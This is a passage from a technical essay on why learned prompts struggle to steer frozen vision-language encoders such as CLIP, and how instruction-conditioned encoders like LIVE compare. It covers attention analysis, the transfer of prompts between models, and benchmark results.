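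Gavrikov and colleagues tested only neutral templates on CLIP. The shape bias of ViT-L/14 was 60.2 percent with bare class names and 61.0 percent with the average of 80 templates. The largest change in any model they tested this way was 3.1 points. Neutral rewording also moved LLaVA-NeXT 7B by only about one point, so these figures don't show that CLIP is harder to steer. CoOp's small effect on shape bias doesn't show this either, because CoOp was trained for accuracy on ordinary photographs. One could measure how far prompts can steer CLIP by tuning them on cue-conflict pictures, with the texture class as the correct label, and then testing them on new pictures.

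### Missing information

A prompt can fail for several reasons, which need different remedies. The most basic is that the embedding may lack the needed information. If heavy noise destroyed the detail before the image reached the encoder, changing the weights won't recover it either.

It is harder to show that an encoder has lost something the picture contains. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) reports results on MMVP, a benchmark of similar-looking pictures that differ in a detail such as an object's orientation. CLIP's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel inputs scored 20.0 percent overall and got none of the orientation questions right. A similar model with about 5 billion parameters scored 33.3 percent. These scores are low, but the encoders may still have kept the details, because the scores come from written texts, and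 CLIP's embeddings often contain information that written texts fail to pick out.

A probe on the frozen embeddings can help explain why a tuned prompt fails. If a linear probe succeeds where the prompt fails, the embeddings contain the information but the prompt doesn't use it. If a more flexible probe also fails despite plenty of training data, the information is probably missing, and the fix has to change the image embedding.

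### Directions that a prompt cannot reach

The text encoder's weights limit which embeddings a prompt can produce, but learned vectors can produce more of them than words can. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) tried each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of LLaMA-7B, a language model, as a prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they chose vectors freely instead of using tokens, they found 46,812, and their search wasn't exhaustive.

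They also proved that a transformer's weights can be chosen so that a single learned vector can select any mapping from an input token to an output token. But a CLIP user has to work with the weights that training produced.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a network first learned to predict tosses of coins whose bias could take any value. It was then tested on only two kinds of coin, with biases of 20 and 80 percent. Learned prompts improved the network's predictions but couldn't make them optimal. A prompt can be thought of as a record of past tosses. A long record can narrow the likely bias to a small range, but no record can leave 20 and 80 percent as the only possibilities. Changing the weights can do more because it can alter how the network uses each toss.

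For objects, CLIP's text encoder seems to have few such restrictions. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 vectors, each to stand for one of 40 visual concepts. They started each vector at an ordinary word and limited how far it could move. Performance stopped improving once the vector could move half the distance to the nearest other word, and unrelated starting words worked as well as the concept's own name. A vector still closest to "cat" could make an image generator draw a vase.

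This doesn't show that prompts can reach every low-level property, because all 40 concepts were things people name, and text encoders learned from captions full of such names. The tuned quality prompts are better evidence that prompts can reach appearance, since CoOp-style tuning found a direction that predicted people's ratings well. But on aircraft, training CLIP's whole text encoder beat tuning a shared context, so the context couldn't reach the best class embeddings there.

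### Content and appearance in overlapping directions

Even when the embedding contains a property and the text encoder can express it, that property may overlap with another, as ink colour does with the written word. Teker and colleagues found a consistent bias towards the written word in both contrastive models and models that generate text, so adding a language model doesn't remove the problem.

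Their measurements on CLIP suggest that a small overlap between the vector for a written word and the text for an ink colour can make CLIP name the wrong ink. Suppose a picture shows the word BLUE in red ink, and the text for each ink colour points exactly along the matching ink vector. If the ink vector has length 1, it adds 1 to the score for red ink and 0.79, the average cosine between two ink vectors, to the score for blue ink, which gives red a lead of 0.21. The word vector has a length of about 2, so if its cosine with the blue-ink text is more than 0.105 higher than with the red-ink text, it outweighs that lead and CLIP answers blue.

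A better prompt can reduce the overlap, at a price. Let the unit vector $a$ represent blur and the unit vector $c$ some kind of content, with cosine $\rho$ between them. The read-out direction

$$r=a-\rho c$$

ignores that content, because $r\cdot c=0$. But for each unit of its length it responds to blur with a strength of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ instead of 1. That leaves 87 percent of the signal when $\rho$ is 0.5, 44 percent when it is 0.9 and 14 percent when it is 0.99. Other variation between pictures doesn't shrink with it, so the score becomes noisier. A real prompt also has to avoid many kinds of content at once, and the text encoder may not be able to produce the direction that does this best.

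### Overfitting and new models

A prompt may also learn a direction that works only on its training data. For example, CoOp scored 11 points below untuned CLIP on classes absent from training. More than half of this gap disappeared with the settings used for CoCoOp, so prompts can avoid much of it.

A prompt pair for sharp and blurred pictures always has the same two classes, but it has to work on new subjects and new kinds of blur. The remedy is more varied training data, or a prompt with less freedom to fit chance patterns in the training set. Longer prompts don't always work better. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which tuned vectors for language models, found that performance rose with the number of vectors and then fell slightly. The best number was about 200 for summarising texts and about 10 for describing tables.

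Learned prompts also tend to fail when moved to another model. Trabucco and colleagues tested this with an image generator, an object detector and a CLIP-style classifier. For each pair of models, they fitted a linear map between the vectors of more than 40,000 shared words. Ordinary words left out of the fitting worked nearly as well after mapping, but the learned vectors lost much of their performance.

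The explanation seems to lie in the text encoder's deeper layers. When a vector near "strawberry" had been trained to stand for "sombrero", the encoder's early layers still grouped it with strawberries, and the image generator drew strawberries if it used only those layers. The representation shifted gradually, reaching the sombrero by the final layers. Trabucco and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a small change to an input exploits the details of one network's weights. It would also help explain why the words nearest to CoOp's learned vectors make so little sense.

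The experiment may exaggerate the problem of moving prompts between models, because limiting how far a vector could move kept many of them near unrelated words. If a vector is near "strawberry" in one model, a linear map will probably place it near "strawberry" in another. The three models also perform different tasks. Moving a quality prompt between two versions of CLIP might work better, but retuning it would be safer. A written pair such as "Good photo." and "Bad photo." needs no new training, even if its accuracy varies between models.

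### What a prefix can do to attention

An image-side prompt can avoid the limits of the text encoder, but the image encoder's frozen attention weights impose others. Petrov and colleagues analysed prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors before a language model's input at every layer, much as deep prompting does in an image encoder. Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$ and $A_{ij}$ the attention it gives to token $j$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the ratio between its attention to two tokens is

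$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}}=\exp\left(x_i^{\top}H(x_j-x_k)\right)$$

where $H$ combines the layer's frozen attention weights. The prefix doesn't appear in this ratio, so within that layer it can't change the original tokens' relative shares of attention.

Fine-tuning can change how the class token divides its attention between parts of an image, because it replaces $H$ with $H+\Delta H$. When the class token divides its attention three to two between a dog and a lawn, the exponent is 0.41. Fine-tuning can move the exponent to −0.41, which changes the split to two to three.

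Petrov and colleagues tested a small transformer that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but with prefix-tuning it failed to learn this and kept attending to the smallest numbers first.

The layer's output is still a weighted average of what the original tokens and the prefix contribute. A single prefix vector always contributes the same direction, and the picture or text affects only how much of it the layer adds. Several prefix vectors could contribute several directions, but in practice the way attention was divided among them hardly varied with the input. Petrov and colleagues suggest that this is because each vector has to both attract attention and set the direction of the output.

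These restrictions apply to a single layer with given inputs. They loosen over multiple layers, because by the second layer the prompts have already changed the other tokens' vectors. Prompt tokens added only before the first layer of an image encoder can also attend to the image patches, so their contribution in later layers can depend on the image.

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of depth in large language models. Prefixes changed the attention patterns considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. Yet prefix-tuning performed worse than LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights. An inability to change attention therefore can't fully explain why prefix-tuning performed worse.

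Wang and colleagues blame a trade-off in how the layer divides its attention between the prefix and the input. A prefix that receives little attention has little effect, but one that receives a lot leaves too little for the input. CLIP's ViT-B/16 processes 196 image patches and a class token. If attention were uniform, one prompt token would receive about 0.5 percent of it, and 50 prompt tokens would receive about 20 percent. A trained token can receive more than a uniform share, but that leaves less for the image. The problem is probably milder in CLIP than in language models, because the number of patches is fixed while texts can become very long.

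Their method avoids the trade-off by leaving the ordinary attention output unchanged and adding a separate learned term. With few training examples, it beat prefix-tuning by an average of 29.4 percent and LoRA by 8.1 percent across six settings. The learned term is a matrix inside each layer. With one design choice, the term becomes a small neural network, and the method then has more in common with changing the weights than with writing a prompt.

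In *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) argue that prompts can, in principle, make some pretrained transformers approximate any function in a broad class. This may not be true of CLIP, and even where such a prompt exists, gradient descent may not find it from a few labelled images.

### An encoder that takes instructions

Changing the weights removes many of these limits but can have side effects. For example, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet reduces its shape bias. Fine-tuning for a single task also specializes the encoder for that task.

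Mao and colleagues instead trained an image encoder to accept a different instruction each time. Their system, LIVE, starts from SigLIP. The frozen text encoder embeds a question, a learned linear layer turns the result into extra tokens, and these enter the image encoder beside the patches. For image $x$ and question $q$, the embedding is

$$z=E(x,T(q))$$

where $T$ is the text encoder and $E$ the image encoder. Training moves $z$ towards the text embedding of the right answer and away from those of other answers. The extra tokens resemble an image-side prompt, but they come from a sentence, and the encoder's weights have changed so that it can make use of them.

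On GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the model has to pick the right answer text. These are the results for SigLIP's ViT-B/16:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary image embedding, compared with the answers | 12.0% |
| Question embedding added to the image embedding | 12.8% |
| Question added to every answer text | 13.0% |
| LIVE | 71.2% |

The gap is large partly because the three alternatives had little chance. The ordinary embedding doesn't depend on the question. Adding the question's embedding to the image embedding changes an answer's score by the same amount for every picture, apart from rescaling, and adding the question to every answer mostly cancels out. The results show that LIVE can answer questions, but a fairer comparison would be with a frozen encoder that has a prompt tuned for each kind of question.

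LIVE also scored 76.3 percent on MMVP, 34 points above the best earlier system that Mao and colleagues list, but this may overstate its lead. In each of the nine categories, the older encoders' scores are multiples of one fifteenth, while two of LIVE's are multiples of one thirtieth. This suggests that the older encoders had to get both pictures in a pair right, while LIVE got credit for single pictures. If so, LIVE's errors on 23.7 percent of pictures could have affected at most 47.4 percent of pairs. It would then have got at least 52.6 percent of pairs right, still above the best earlier system's 42.0 percent.

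Tests on ImageNet pictures with words written on them measure steering more directly. Accuracy at naming the written word rose from 10.5 percent with the ordinary encoder to 39.0 percent with LIVE. Accuracy at naming the object despite a misleading label rose only from 48.3 percent to 51.5 percent when LIVE was given the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" LIVE therefore helped much more with reading the word than with ignoring it.

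The training took a lot of data and compute. Mao and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write about 16.4 million questions and answers for ImageNet's training pictures. They then trained on 256 of Google's TPU cores for 122,000 steps of 8,192 examples each, about 60 passes through the data. CoOp, by comparison, trains 8,192 numbers on a few labelled pictures per class.

LIVE also became worse at ordinary classification, and its ImageNet accuracy dropped to 49.3 percent without an instruction. An automated search for better wording found the instruction "Classify the main object," which raised accuracy to 68.2 percent. So the wording of prompts still matters after the weights have changed. Mao and colleagues also warn that the frozen text encoder limits LIVE to fairly simple instructions and may handle negation badly.

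The encoder's control over low-level information remains largely untested. The most common type of training question asked what material something was made of, so the training covered surface appearance. But when the researchers left all questions about what they call fundamental properties out of training, accuracy on those questions was 74.1 percent, compared with 82 to 83 percent for three other groups left out in the same way. An encoder not trained on questions about blur or compression might do worse still. Adding such questions would be easy, since researchers can blur or compress a picture by a known amount.

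Instructions also limit how embeddings can be reused. CLIP embeds each photograph only once, and a new text prompt then takes almost no compute. LIVE's embedding depends on the question, so its image encoder must process every photograph again for each new question.
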